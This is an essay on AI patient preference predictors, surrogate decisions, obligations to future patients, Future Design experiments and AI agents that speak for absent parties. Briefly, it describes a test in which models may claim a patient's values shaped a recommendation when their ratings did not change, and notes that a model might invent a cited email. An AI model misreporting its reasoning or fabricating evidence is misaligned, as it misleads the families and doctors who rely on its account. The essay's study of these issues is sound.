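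Evidence about language models is less direct. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind used long interviews with 1,052 people to build a simulation of each one. The simulations matched people's answers to a general survey of social attitudes about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

This doesn't mean that the simulations were right 85% of the time. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the simulations would have been right 68% of the time (0.85 × 80%). Earp and colleagues nevertheless say that "85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also reads the result as plain accuracy, but denies that it supports the P4. The researchers put each interview directly into the model's prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned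 on years of messages, which Marchegiani expects to work less well.

Tests on treatment choices have mostly measured how well AI predicts averages. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report that language models such as GPT-4 predicted average patient choices with about 70% accuracy in earlier work. They say it is unclear whether language models can also predict how individuals differ, which the models would need to do for the 30 patients in the example above.

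*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* comes closer to testing this. The researchers constructed 50 simulated patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They gave GPT-4 up to 28 answers from each simulated patient and had it predict 20 further choices between treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. Such a test can show whether a model picks up one person's pattern of trade-offs, but it doesn't capture how a real patient's preferences can change from day to day.

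A model also has to use the evidence it has. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 and three other models recommend treatment for the same patient with and without a sentence about her values, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. Each model rates how aggressive its recommended treatment is, from 1 to 5, and reports whether the patient's values influenced it. If a model reports an influence but its ratings are the same with and without that sentence, the surrogate has no reason to trust the report.

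Researchers have more experience predicting how competent patients will feel after treatment. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 such studies, about half of them on orthopaedic surgery. The median of the best scores was 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In studies that ranked the inputs, patients' own answers before treatment were among the strongest predictors of their answers afterwards, which gives some support to using personal evidence.

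Balch and colleagues think a patient preference predictor (PPP) does essentially the same task as a tool that predicts how patients would rate their lives after treatment, since a patient who would rate that life highly would presumably want the treatment. That is often true, but some Jehovah's Witnesses would refuse a blood transfusion no matter how well they would feel afterwards.

#### The ACPAgent workshops

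In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) built ACPAgent, an AI proxy that runs on GPT-4o, and invited 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train it to represent them. Participants first told it which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life after a possible stroke. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR, then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and its reasons. Their choices and comments fed into the next round.

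After seeing ACPAgent's recommendations, participants said they agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, they had chosen the opposite beforehand, so ACPAgent matched their earlier choices in only 56 of 75 cases (74.7%).

A rule that picked the more common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. The comparison favours the rule, which depends on already knowing these 15 people's answers, but it suggests that personalisation added little in this small group.

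The 86.7% therefore measures how often competent people accepted a recommendation after reading an argument for it. Sim and colleagues see the nine changes of mind as a sign that influence ran both ways. Such influence may be useful while a person can still reflect and answer back. One participant said the program gave them "words that describe what I'm feeling", while another complained that it was too agreeable to help anyone think.

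An unconscious patient can't accept or reject a recommendation, so nobody can measure this kind of agreement after a patient loses capacity. To estimate how accurate ACPAgent would be for such patients, researchers would have to hide its answers from participants, stop it from learning from their corrections, and compare its predictions with choices the participants made independently. Even then, participants would be choosing for imagined illnesses, which is also a problem in studies of human surrogates.

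Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Others had seen relatives struggle. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. A tool that only reminded him of her words might have been enough.

### What surrogates want from a predictor

The 26 surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had all made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one supported a patient preference predictor, and some of them valued it as a starting point. One said it would be better than "a scratch piece of paper", and a woman married for more than sixty years thought it might reassure her that she wasn't alone.

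Their support was conditional, with 24 of the 26 saying that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. Five feared that hospitals would use it to deny patients expensive care they needed, particularly if surrogates lost control over its use.

This fear is reasonable. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications and found that the arguments in favour included avoiding unnecessary treatment and reducing healthcare costs. If most patients like the stroke patient would refuse a ventilator, a hospital that follows the prediction will save money and free a bed, and it can say, perhaps correctly, that it is respecting her wishes. But the managers who choose the predictor also have an interest in what it predicts, so surrogates have reason to ask who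 controls it.

*Surrogate Perspectives* suggests that an independent board might oversee the development and use of a patient preference predictor (PPP). The paper interviewed a convenience sample of people in three American cities, so its results can't show how common the fear is.

Patients may not want surrogates to make the final decision. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. Other research cited in the interview study found that most patients prefer the method that predicts their wishes most accurately, even if another would be less stressful for their families. If the stroke patient had asked for a predictor and her sister refused to look at it, they would disagree about how to make the decision, and perhaps also about the ventilator. People could prevent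 this by stating in an advance directive whether they want a predictor used.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is of no use, whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. A P4 should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should do so because of the patient's own values. Otherwise it is no more personal than a patient preference predictor (PPP). Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed.

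Suppose that a month before the crash Alice wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) trained on that message might correctly answer that she would refuse life support. But her doctors could read the message themselves, which makes the P4 unnecessary. They would also see that the message was recent and serious and that she wrote it to someone she trusted. Fine-tuning discards most of this context, so the P4 gives a poorer account of the evidence.

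If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer, using patterns from the general text used to train the original model. It might connect her taste for horror films with a preference about life support because the two went together in other people's writing. Even if the answer is right, it isn't based on her values. It may also mislead her family, who will believe it came from her own messages, especially if the program imitates her voice.

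In the most realistic case, the evidence about what the patient, Alice, would want is mixed. Her church taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she repeated this to her family for years. She recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but hid this from her family. Marchegiani expects a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) to repeat the older view simply because it appears more often.

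As an alternative, Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever (PPR), which would search the patient's records and quote the relevant passages with their dates and sources. Alice's family and doctors would read the passages for and against life support and decide for themselves. If the search found nothing, they would know they had no personal evidence of her wishes.

#### What the defence answers

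Earp and colleagues published their defence of the P4 a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it isn't a reply. It does address an earlier version of the worry, raised by Starke and Jox, that a P4 might fall back on the most common view in its original training. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem. Developers can choose how much of the model to retrain and how many times to run the patient's data through it, and experiments will show which settings work.

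That might stop a P4 from ignoring evidence, but it can't supply evidence that doesn't exist. Marchegiani also responds to the suggestion that developers should give important messages more weight, arguing that if they already know which messages are important, the doctors can read those messages.

Earp and colleagues offer a better answer with their example of a P4 that explains its predictions. It might predict that John wouldn't want to live without being able to communicate, and cite an email he wrote to a friend in 1990 in which he said so. Surrogates could then judge whether the reason is good. But a language model can invent an email, so somebody would have to find the original. Anyone who does that is using the P4 much as Marchegiani would have them use a PPR.

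The PPR has its own weakness, which shows in Marchegiani's sample output. The output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the evidence that she might not want life-sustaining treatment. Many people who want every chance of survival are also willing to donate their organs if they die, so listing the registration there is an interpretation, which the PPR is supposed to leave to the family. A family that saw only the passages the program selected might not notice what it left out.

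Marchegiani's argument also works best when the evidence is a few clear statements. The stroke patient may instead have left hundreds of weak clues in how she chose earlier treatments, wrote about her mother's illness and weighed other risks. Her sister might combine these clues badly, and a P4 could conceivably combine them better. No test has yet shown this, and the Swiss result comes from structured survey answers, so it isn't evidence that a fine-tuned language model could do it.

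Neither side fully answers the other. Marchegiani is right that a family should see the patient's actual words wherever they exist, and that a guess based on other people should be labeled as such. But someone must still turn the words into a decision, as Earp and colleagues point out. This matters most for patients with no surrogate, since research cited in *Surrogate Perspectives* found that doctors are even worse than relatives at predicting patients' wishes.

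To narrow the disagreement, researchers could recruit competent people and their likely surrogates, then show some surrogates retrieved passages, others a P4's answer, and others neither. They should report the results separately for people with unusual wishes. They could also delete the relevant passages and rerun the P4. If its answers and apparent confidence stayed the same, it had not been using those passages.

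### Can a prediction respect autonomy?

Some critics would object to a PPP even if its predictions were always right. They think respecting a formerly competent person means deciding for reasons she would have accepted as her own. Few people would say, "I refuse because most women of my age and education refuse." The P4 was partly a response to this objection, because evidence such as a patient's email about her mother's illness could reflect her own reasons.

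The philosopher Marco Annoni thinks this still misses the point. According to Marchegiani, Annoni argues that autonomy lies in taking part in a decision, and that a person's messages show attitudes and inclinations but seldom amount to an act of choosing. Writing an advance directive is an act of choosing, whereas correctly guessing what someone would have put in one is not.

Earp and colleagues accept that a prediction isn't the patient's own decision. They argue that an incapacitated patient can no longer take part in deciding, and that care that fits her earlier values respects her more than care that doesn't. This seems right as a comparison of the remaining options. But because the prediction isn't her decision, a P4's output should never be treated as a directive, and a hospital should not record it as her consent.

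Annoni's demand could also be met in advance. Commentators on the P4 have suggested that it fill in a draft directive while the person is still competent, for the person to correct and sign. Signing would turn the prediction into a choice. Other critics would rather spend the money on ordinary directives, but Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns for them have had limited success. One danger of a drafted directive, suggested by the ACPAgent workshops, is that people may come to agree with a well-written answer they would not have given themselves.

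Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should find the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if she would have chosen differently. For example, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs from an unconscious patient merely because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse. This aim is humane, but it makes the P4 harder to test. If a patient refused a treatment on a questionnaire but the P4 selected it, the developers could always claim that it had found her deeper values. They would need to say beforehand which kinds of refusal don't count.

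### Patients with thin or biased records

A predictor will probably serve some groups worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of a history of mistrust.

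A patient preference predictor could predict a Black patient's wishes correctly and still raise a moral problem. *Surrogate Perspectives* observes that some people want aggressive treatment because they don't trust staff to do everything they should. A doctor who follows the prediction respects the patient's wish, but also accepts the injustice that helped produce it. Ignoring the prediction would be worse, because a patient who was treated unfairly in the past would then also be denied the care she wants now.

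Language models add biases from their training. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested GPT-4o with questions about end-of-life care and found bias in a substantial proportion of its answers, including answers about advance care planning. The researchers wrote the questions to provoke bias, so the result doesn't show how often bias would appear in ordinary use.

Personal data could correct errors about groups, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* states that models based on a particular patient's data would do much better. But this helps only patients who have left enough data. A retired teacher with thirty years of emails might get a personal prediction, while a farm worker who seldom writes and rarely sees a doctor would get the original model's guess presented as a personal one. Developers should therefore test accuracy separately for people with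 little data, as well as for ethnic groups. Only six of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly considered fairness.

### When preferences change

Most people's end-of-life wishes are fairly stable, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee. In the ACPAgent workshops, 9 of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences within a single session. A model built from five years of a patient's messages might predict preferences the patient no longer holds.

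Earp and colleagues reply that directives and relatives' memories also go out of date, and that a P4 could include material from the last few weeks, when the patient may not have been in touch with her family. This is an advantage if the recent material gets enough weight. Alice's case shows why it might not, since she expressed her new doubts in only a few messages and her old beliefs in hundreds. A surrogate told only that Alice "would want life support" can't tell that her views were shifting, which a dated list of quotations would at least show.

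### Who is responsible for the decision?

Critics fear that families will find a numerical answer hard to reject. If a P4 gives an 80% chance that the stroke patient would refuse the ventilator, her sister may feel she needs proof to disagree. She may also blame herself more if she overrules the program and the patient suffers.

Earp and colleagues want families to be free to ignore a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) unless the patient asked for one, and they want surrogates and the medical team to remain responsible for the decision. They add that surrogates must already give reasons when they disagree with doctors. Their proposal settles who is formally responsible, but a surrogate's freedom in practice depends on how doctors present the prediction and what happens to families who reject it.

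They also suggest that a disagreement between the P4 and a surrogate could be useful, because it might prompt the surrogate to ask whether money, grief or personal values were influencing the choice. Asking might well expose a bad motive, but the disagreement alone isn't proof of one, since the sister may know something the patient never wrote down. Agreement is also weak evidence of a good motive, because a sister who wanted to please the managers would have good reason to welcome a P4 that predicted refusal.

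Both Earp and colleagues and Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of German doctors, who worried that AI could not explain its predictions or take proper account of the individual patient. The doctors also thought AI might save time and reduce bias. Doctors can't easily take responsibility for following a prediction they can't explain, which is another reason to give them the underlying passages.

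### Prediction for children

An adult P4 relies on the values a person had when last competent. A baby has never had such values, and a twelve-year-old's are still forming. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* therefore concludes that a children's version, which it calls a P5, couldn't support substituted judgment as a P4 does for adults. A P5 would instead have to estimate what the child will later think of the decision.

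The paper bases its main example on Hannah Jones, a British girl whose case drew wide publicity in 2008. In the example, Hannah is 12 and her heart is failing after treatment for leukaemia. Doctors recommend a transplant, without which she will probably die within months. She understands this but refuses, and says she won't change her mind. The real Hannah later changed her mind, had the transplant, and said at 18 that she was glad.

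Doctors and parents decide for a baby based on the baby's best interests, and a P5 could at most add a forecast to that judgment. For an adolescent with full capacity, the patient's own wishes usually govern, though she might consult a P5 herself. According to the paper, a P5 would have most value for children in between, like Hannah, who can partly decide. If the P5 predicted that she would almost certainly endorse her refusal later, that would be a reason to respect it, and a prediction of regret would be a reason not to. Neither prediction would be decisive, partly because some ethicists hold that young people who decide carefully have a right to be wrong.

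Building a P5 would require evidence of how similar children's values changed after they faced similar choices, in addition to the child's own messages. The paper discusses a "digital life model", which would combine one person's current values with such evidence and simulate how their outlook might develop. Developers could begin to check it on less serious decisions, where they can wait and ask people later what they think.

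They would also have to decide which future self counts. Hannah might be grateful for the transplant at 18 and worn out by its complications at 30. The decision can shape the later preference too, since a child who has the operation may grow into someone who is glad of it. Children who refuse and die never report what they would have thought at 18, so data from survivors will make treatment look more welcome than it was. A better language model wouldn't fix this, because nobody can collect the missing answers.

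## What can be said on behalf of future people

Hannah Jones could at least tell her doctors what she wanted when she was 12. Someone who will be born in 2045 has no wishes yet and has left no remarks or earlier choices, so a proxy has no evidence on which to base a substituted judgment.

A proxy might instead predict what future people will want, but today's decision will help to form those wishes, as with Hannah's transplant. If the hospital drops the yearly check on its ranking system, its patients in 2070 may never have heard of such a check, and most of them may be content. Even if the proxy correctly predicted that they would be content, this wouldn't show that the hospital had served them well.

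### Patients already alive, and people not yet born

If the hospital's intensive care unit treats only adults, everyone who will need it in the next eighteen years has already been born. Even thirty years from now, the only patients born after the decision will be those under 30. A woman who will have a stroke at 62, thirty years from now, is 32 today, and a survey of residents could record her views about risk and ventilators.

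Within a year or so, a maternity hospital's newborn unit will be treating babies who haven't been conceived yet. A fertility clinic's decisions help determine who will be born. Surveys can't reach these future people, and it is also unclear whether a decision can harm them at all.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the nonidentity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm. Even a split-second delay would probably bring a different sperm to the egg, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. A decision that changes when people conceive therefore changes who is born.

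In one of Parfit's examples, a health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat it. The second would test women who are planning a pregnancy for an incurable condition that has the same effect but always disappears within two months. Doctors would advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. Each programme would mean, say, 1,000 fewer disabled children a year.

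If the service cancels the first programme, 1,000 children will have a disability that treatment would have prevented. If it cancels the second, 1,000 children will also have a disability, but these children would never have existed if the programme had gone ahead, because their parents would have waited and had other children. As long as their lives are worth living, the cancellation has made none of them worse off. Parfit nevertheless thought the two programmes equally worthwhile. This conflicts with a principle many people find obvious, which he put as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

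The problem doesn't apply to the woman who is 32 today. If she is denied a bed at 62 because a ranking system was neglected, she is worse off than she would have been otherwise. The problem might apply to a patient who will be 20 in forty years. Dropping the check will change who works which shift and which patients survive, and eventually who has children and when. That patient may therefore owe his existence to the decision that later harmed him.

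The proxy can usually avoid the puzzle by pointing to the harm to patients who will exist whatever is decided. The philosopher David Heyd gives the example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if burying the glass changes which child they have, the glass can still injure the neighbour's child, and that is enough to make burying it wrong. The proxy needs to solve the puzzle only when all the harm falls on people whose existence depends on the decision, as it might with an AI system that advises couples when to conceive.

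### Ways round the problem

A few philosophers accept the odd conclusion that such decisions wrong nobody. David Boonin suggests that others resist it out of habit, because a poor quality of life is normally a sign that something has made a person worse off. But many people who understand the difference between having a poor quality of life and being made worse off still think it is wrong to use up resources that later generations will need.

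A more popular answer is to treat harm as impersonal and compare how well people live under each option, whoever they turn out to be. Cancelling the second programme is then bad because it leads to 1,000 avoidable disabilities. But if total wellbeing is what matters, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If average wellbeing matters instead, it is wrong to have a very happy child when everyone else is happier still. Some philosophers therefore apply the idea only where one person would be born in place of another. This covers the two programmes, but not policies that change how many people are born.

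Other philosophers appeal to rights. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract, yet the contract seems to violate the child's rights. Parfit doubted that a right settles the matter if its holder is glad to be alive and would waive it. Doctors similarly assume that an unconscious patient would agree to emergency heart surgery. The argument from rights may also imply that too many acts are wrong. A child born to an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would be a slave too, but few people would say that the parents had done wrong.

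A related view holds that bringing someone into a life below a decent minimum harms them, even if they could have had no better life. Its defenders disagree about where the minimum lies. They also have to explain how giving someone the best life open to them can harm them.

The last approach relies on duties to whoever will exist. "The children born here next year" will be healthier under one policy than another, even though the phrase refers to different children in each case. Parfit considered this idea and set it aside. He saw no familiar moral principle that makes an act wrong because the people who fit a description are worse off than the different people who would otherwise have fit it. The actual child has no complaint, since that child would not have existed under the other policy.

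Parfit's objection is serious for a moral theory but matters less for a proxy. A fire inspector protects whoever will be in the building when a fire starts, without having to name them. The member for future patients can likewise represent whoever will be in the hospital's beds.

### What a proxy could claim

The hospital's duty to whoever will be a patient does not specify what it owes them. At a minimum, a proxy could demand that future patients' basic needs be met. Tscherrig, writing for the SDG Lab, notes that the 1987 Brundtland Report defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". Under this standard, the hospital could not let the system decay until it turned away patients who would obviously benefit from a bed. The standard would do little to prevent a slow loss of accuracy that left the service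 worse but still adequate.

Future patients can make a stronger claim, to a fair share of risk and benefit. Dropping the yearly check gives all the saved time to today's staff and patients and leaves later patients with all the risk. The member for future patients might accept a check every second year, or ask the hospital to spend some of the saved hours on better records. The managers could reply that patients in 2055 will have better drugs and machines and will do better than today's patients even with poorer rankings. That reply assumes fairness covers everything future patients inherit, not only what this committee does to them. The committee's own effects seem the right measure here, since the managers can't take credit for drugs they didn't invent.

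Keeping decisions reversible would protect future patients without anyone having to know what they will want. Reversibility is harder to maintain than an off switch, because using the AI system changes the hospital.

The effect on training data is the least visible. When the system ranks a patient low and doctors give the bed to someone else, the hospital never learns how the first patient would have fared in intensive care. Its records show only that patients ranked low often die. If developers train the next version on those records, it may rank similar patients low again, and a later committee can't recover the missing outcomes. The proxy could ask the hospital to draw lots when two patients rank almost level, and to record the outcomes. It could also ask doctors to write down their own ranking in a sample of cases before they see the system's.

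Defaults also become harder to remove over time. If a ranking takes effect unless a doctor overrides it, managers will gradually plan staffing and bed numbers around it.

Doctors may also lose the skill to work without the system, or to notice when it is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall, but a proxy could reasonably ask that the hospital's doctors regularly rank some patients without the system.

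A later committee can reverse a decision and restore the yearly check, but it can't bring back patients who died in the meantime. Keeping the decision reversible also means maintaining old skills, which takes staff time that could help patients now.

The fourth claim comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which argues that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Future patients can't reject anything yet, so the proxy compares the objections that people in each position would have. Staff could object to keeping the check because it takes several days a year, but a future patient seems to have a much stronger objection to dropping it, since a bad ranking might kill her. But if the check saves only one patient in thousands, it's unclear whether the proxy should press the objection of the one who would die without it or the much weaker objection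 that each patient has to a tiny risk.

Reversibility looks the most useful of the four for patients in the distant future, because the proxy has to guess so little about them to argue for it. The proxy knows enough about patients who will arrive in the next decade to argue about fair shares as well.

### How much weight future interests should get

Suppose the committee accepts that dropping the check will harm later patients. It still has to weigh that harm against this year's savings.

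Uncertainty is a good reason to give a distant harm less weight. The hospital may replace the system in five years, or a new treatment may make intensive care unnecessary for many patients. The proxy should estimate the probability of each and let the committee debate the estimates. If the proxy says only that the future is uncertain, the committee can too easily ignore a harm that is distant but likely.

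The number of people affected can support the opposite conclusion. A unit that treats 400 people a year will treat 12,000 over thirty years. If dropping the check raised each patient's risk of death by one in a thousand, about 12 of them would die because of it, even though the added risk to each was small. The proxy can count these deaths without accepting the repugnant conclusion, because its job is to protect the patients who come, not to increase their number.

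A harder dispute is over pure time discounting, which counts a harm for less merely because it happens later. Economists also discount future money because money can earn interest and because an extra pound will matter less to future people if they are richer, but neither reason makes a later death less bad.

For a simple example, suppose that dropping the check would free staff to prevent 5 deaths this year but would cause 8 deaths in thirty years' time. These numbers are invented, and the 8 deaths are certain. With a yearly discount rate r, the later deaths count as

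8 ÷ (1 + r)³⁰.

| Yearly rate for time alone | Weight of the 8 later deaths | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | Keep the check |
| 0.1% | 7.8 | Keep the check |
| 1.5% | 5.1 | Keep the check, barely |
| 3% | 3.3 | Drop the check |

The answer changes at a discount rate of about 1.6%. Economists on different sides of the argument have used different rates. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1%, only to allow for the chance that humanity would die out, while William Nordhaus used 1.5% in his climate models.

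Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, called pure time discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The usual argument is that a person's suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, just as it matters equally wherever it occurs. Kenneth Arrow objected that treating all generations equally would require the present one to save an unreasonable share of its income for the many that follow. People may also be entitled to care more about their own children than about strangers born centuries later. When Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed experts on discounting, the most common answer for the pure time discount rate was 0%, but the average was 1.1%.

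Arrow's point is a good reason to limit what the present generation must give up. The committee could set that limit openly instead of pretending that later deaths matter less. The case for discounting is especially weak when the future patient is already alive. At a 3% discount rate, the 32-year-old woman's death at 62 would count for about 41% of a death today, which would be hard to justify to her.

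The calculation needs to account for time and uncertainty separately. If there were a 50% chance that the hospital would replace the system before it did any harm, the expected number of later deaths would be 4, and the calculation would favor dropping the check even with no discount for time. A committee that also applied a 3% rate "because the future is uncertain" would be counting the uncertainty twice.

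### The Future Design experiments

A committee can agree on a standard without caring about it. In the early 2010s, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues began developing, in Japan, a method called Future Design. It is meant to change how people decide by having them speak as members of a later generation.

The first experiment used groups of three students, each group standing for one generation. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B) and share the money among its members. If it chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, and if it chose B they stayed the same. Every group therefore earned more by choosing A, but if they all chose A, the fourth group would get only 900 yen.

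In some groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) reports that this raised the share of groups choosing the sustainable option from 28% to 60%. The other two members were also less likely to favour the unsustainable option, with 46% ending up in favour of it, compared with 72% of participants in ordinary groups.

The representatives received a share of their own group's money, like everyone else, and had no financial reason to argue for later groups. Of the 33 whose final view the researchers recorded, 23 favoured B and ten favoured the option that took money from the later groups they represented. The role therefore influenced the representatives' views but didn't guarantee their loyalty to those groups.

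The result did not carry over to adults in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, report that making one member a "minister of future" had no effect. They then had all three members discuss what they would ask for if they were the next group. Afterwards, the members chose again from their own position and settled any difference between the two answers by anonymous vote.

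Researchers in Nepal tried something other than role-play, publishing each group's reasons and preserving them for later groups.

| Setting and method | Sustainable choices without it | Sustainable choices with it |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Japan, one member speaks for later groups | 28% | 60% |
| Adults in Dhaka, one member speaks for later groups | 31% | 29% |
| Adults in Dhaka, all members first imagine being the next group | 31% | 81% |
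| Nepal, reasons published for later groups | 64% | 85% |

Shahrier and colleagues think the single representative failed in Dhaka because about 77% of their participants were "proself", meaning they tended to put their own gains first in a separate game. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit well with the Japanese experiment, where the representative made the most difference in groups that were not entirely "prosocial". Those groups often had one or two generous members, so perhaps a representative needs at least one ally.

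The jump to 81% is large, but other differences between the games may explain part of it. The researchers ran the ordinary games in early 2015 and the new version in mid-2016. Only the new version had the anonymous vote, which might have let some members support B without arguing for it. Still, 80% of groups with no prosocial member chose B under the new method, compared with 12% in the ordinary game, and the change in voting procedure seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

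#### Use by local governments

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method in 2015 to help plan for 2060. Over six months, some residents discussed the future from a present-day perspective, while others put on traditional festival coats and imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. According to Saijo, the first group mostly talked about current problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The second was more inventive and proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park in honour of an author who had climbed it. In a later session on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own water rates, and the town then raised them.

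Yahaba residents' acceptance of higher water bills to spare later residents is better evidence than a choice in a game, because real people had to pay. But Yahaba had no comparison town, and its residents might have accepted higher rates after any careful discussion of old pipes. Other Japanese cities have tried the method. *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply* (Hara, Ikenaga and Arai, 2025) describes its use with officials who make water policy in a Japanese municipality. United Nations University describes a workshop that the office of Wales's future generations commissioner held in Cardiff.

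Older people often do well in these exercises, according to United Nations University. Younger participants imagining 2050 tended to mention flying cars and gadgets, while older ones thought more about how society would work. Saijo makes a similar observation but calls it his subjective judgment. If the observation is correct, a hospital choosing someone to speak for future patients shouldn't assume it needs the youngest candidate.

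#### What role-play cannot show

In the games, everyone knows what the next group wants because the researchers have defined its interest as more money. The experiments therefore test whether people will give weight to a known interest, not whether they can discover what future people want. A committee member who imagines being a patient in 2055 may argue harder for accurate rankings, but can't know whether such patients would trade some accuracy for a doctor who could explain the decision. The residents who proposed the nature park were also expressing the love they had in 2015 for the mountain and its author.

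Putting on the coat also does not give anyone authority to decide. The people who played residents of 2060 in Yahaba were volunteers. The town had participants vote on particular proposals that fitted its existing goals, and did not adopt the volunteers' vision as its official plan.

A change in attitude may not lead to a change in behaviour. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three studies with 8,775 people, two of which asked some participants to imagine leading a committee that protects future generations. This increased the moral concern they reported for people in the distant future. In the first study, however, the comparison group did no exercise, so participants may partly have given the answer that the task invited. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they took some of what they gave to future people from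 members of their own groups. A hospital should expect a similar trade-off, since its beds and staff hours are also limited.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Ghinna and Kotani (2025), in *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs*, reviewed 119 papers on future generations and found few that tracked long-term changes in behaviour. Saijo was an author of 23 of these papers and Kotani of 18, so much of the evidence comes from people who developed the method. Independent teams could test it on committees that meet for years, where a member who speaks for the future must keep working with the same colleagues.

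## AI agents that speak for absent parties in group decisions

An AI agent that speaks for an absent party is a language model that follows a discussion and contributes on that party's behalf. Such an agent is a tempting choice to represent future patients because it gets no share of this year's savings and has no colleagues to keep happy, although whoever runs it may have both. A patient preference predictor only has to estimate, for a surrogate, what one patient would choose. An agent in a meeting also has to decide when to speak and how to respond when managers push back.

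### The parts of an agent

The agent needs evidence about the party it represents. For a living person, this can be an interview, old emails or transcripts of earlier meetings. For future patients, developers might supply population forecasts, a survey of residents, and records of how well past rankings predicted survival. If they supply nothing, the agent will rely on what its training data contained about patients in general.

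Developers then tell the model how to use the evidence, through written instructions or further training. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares two kinds of instruction for a model that votes on someone's behalf. With a delegate prompt, the model gives a yes or no vote and a reason. With a trustee prompt, it scores how well each outcome would serve the person over time. One version of the trustee prompt uses five-year steps up to thirty years ahead. Future patients have no present opinion for a delegate to copy, so their agent has to be a trustee that scores outcomes by its own judgment of their interests.

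The agent also needs a rule for when to speak. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attends meetings for an absent participant. It starts with a profile of the participant and a briefing of points they might make. After every turn, it updates a short record of the topic, the decisions and open questions, who holds which view, what people have covered, and whose turn it is to talk. In a separate step, it then picks a point from the briefing and decides whether to raise it now or stay silent. The model writes a sentence only after that step.

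Finally, the agent's words need a way to affect the decision. The agent may vote or rank draft texts, or a human chair may read out its comments.

A living person who misses a meeting can read the transcript, object to what the agent said, and correct its profile. Each correction also shows the developers where the agent goes wrong. A patient of 2055 will never do this for a meeting held today. If the agent wrongly assumes that future patients care more about speed than accuracy, the mistake will remain until somebody else notices it, and nobody else can confirm it with authority. The unconscious stroke patient can't object now either, but she may recover and object later.

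### The proposal for an "AI Voice"

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), management researchers at University College London, propose in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* that AI systems speak for future generations and for nature. They use "AI Voice" to mean the text, sound or video that such a system produces as a proxy. An early example they give is a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF, where AI narrated possible futures for Britain's environment. Visitors, including policymakers, then discussed those futures.

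Their most useful idea is to separate the right to speak from the right to decide. This gives four possible roles, shown here with hospital examples.

| Role | May speak | May decide | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserves time on the agenda for later patients |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Forecasts how rankings would decay without the yearly check |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides staff hours between the check and other work by a fixed formula |
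| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues for the check and votes on it |

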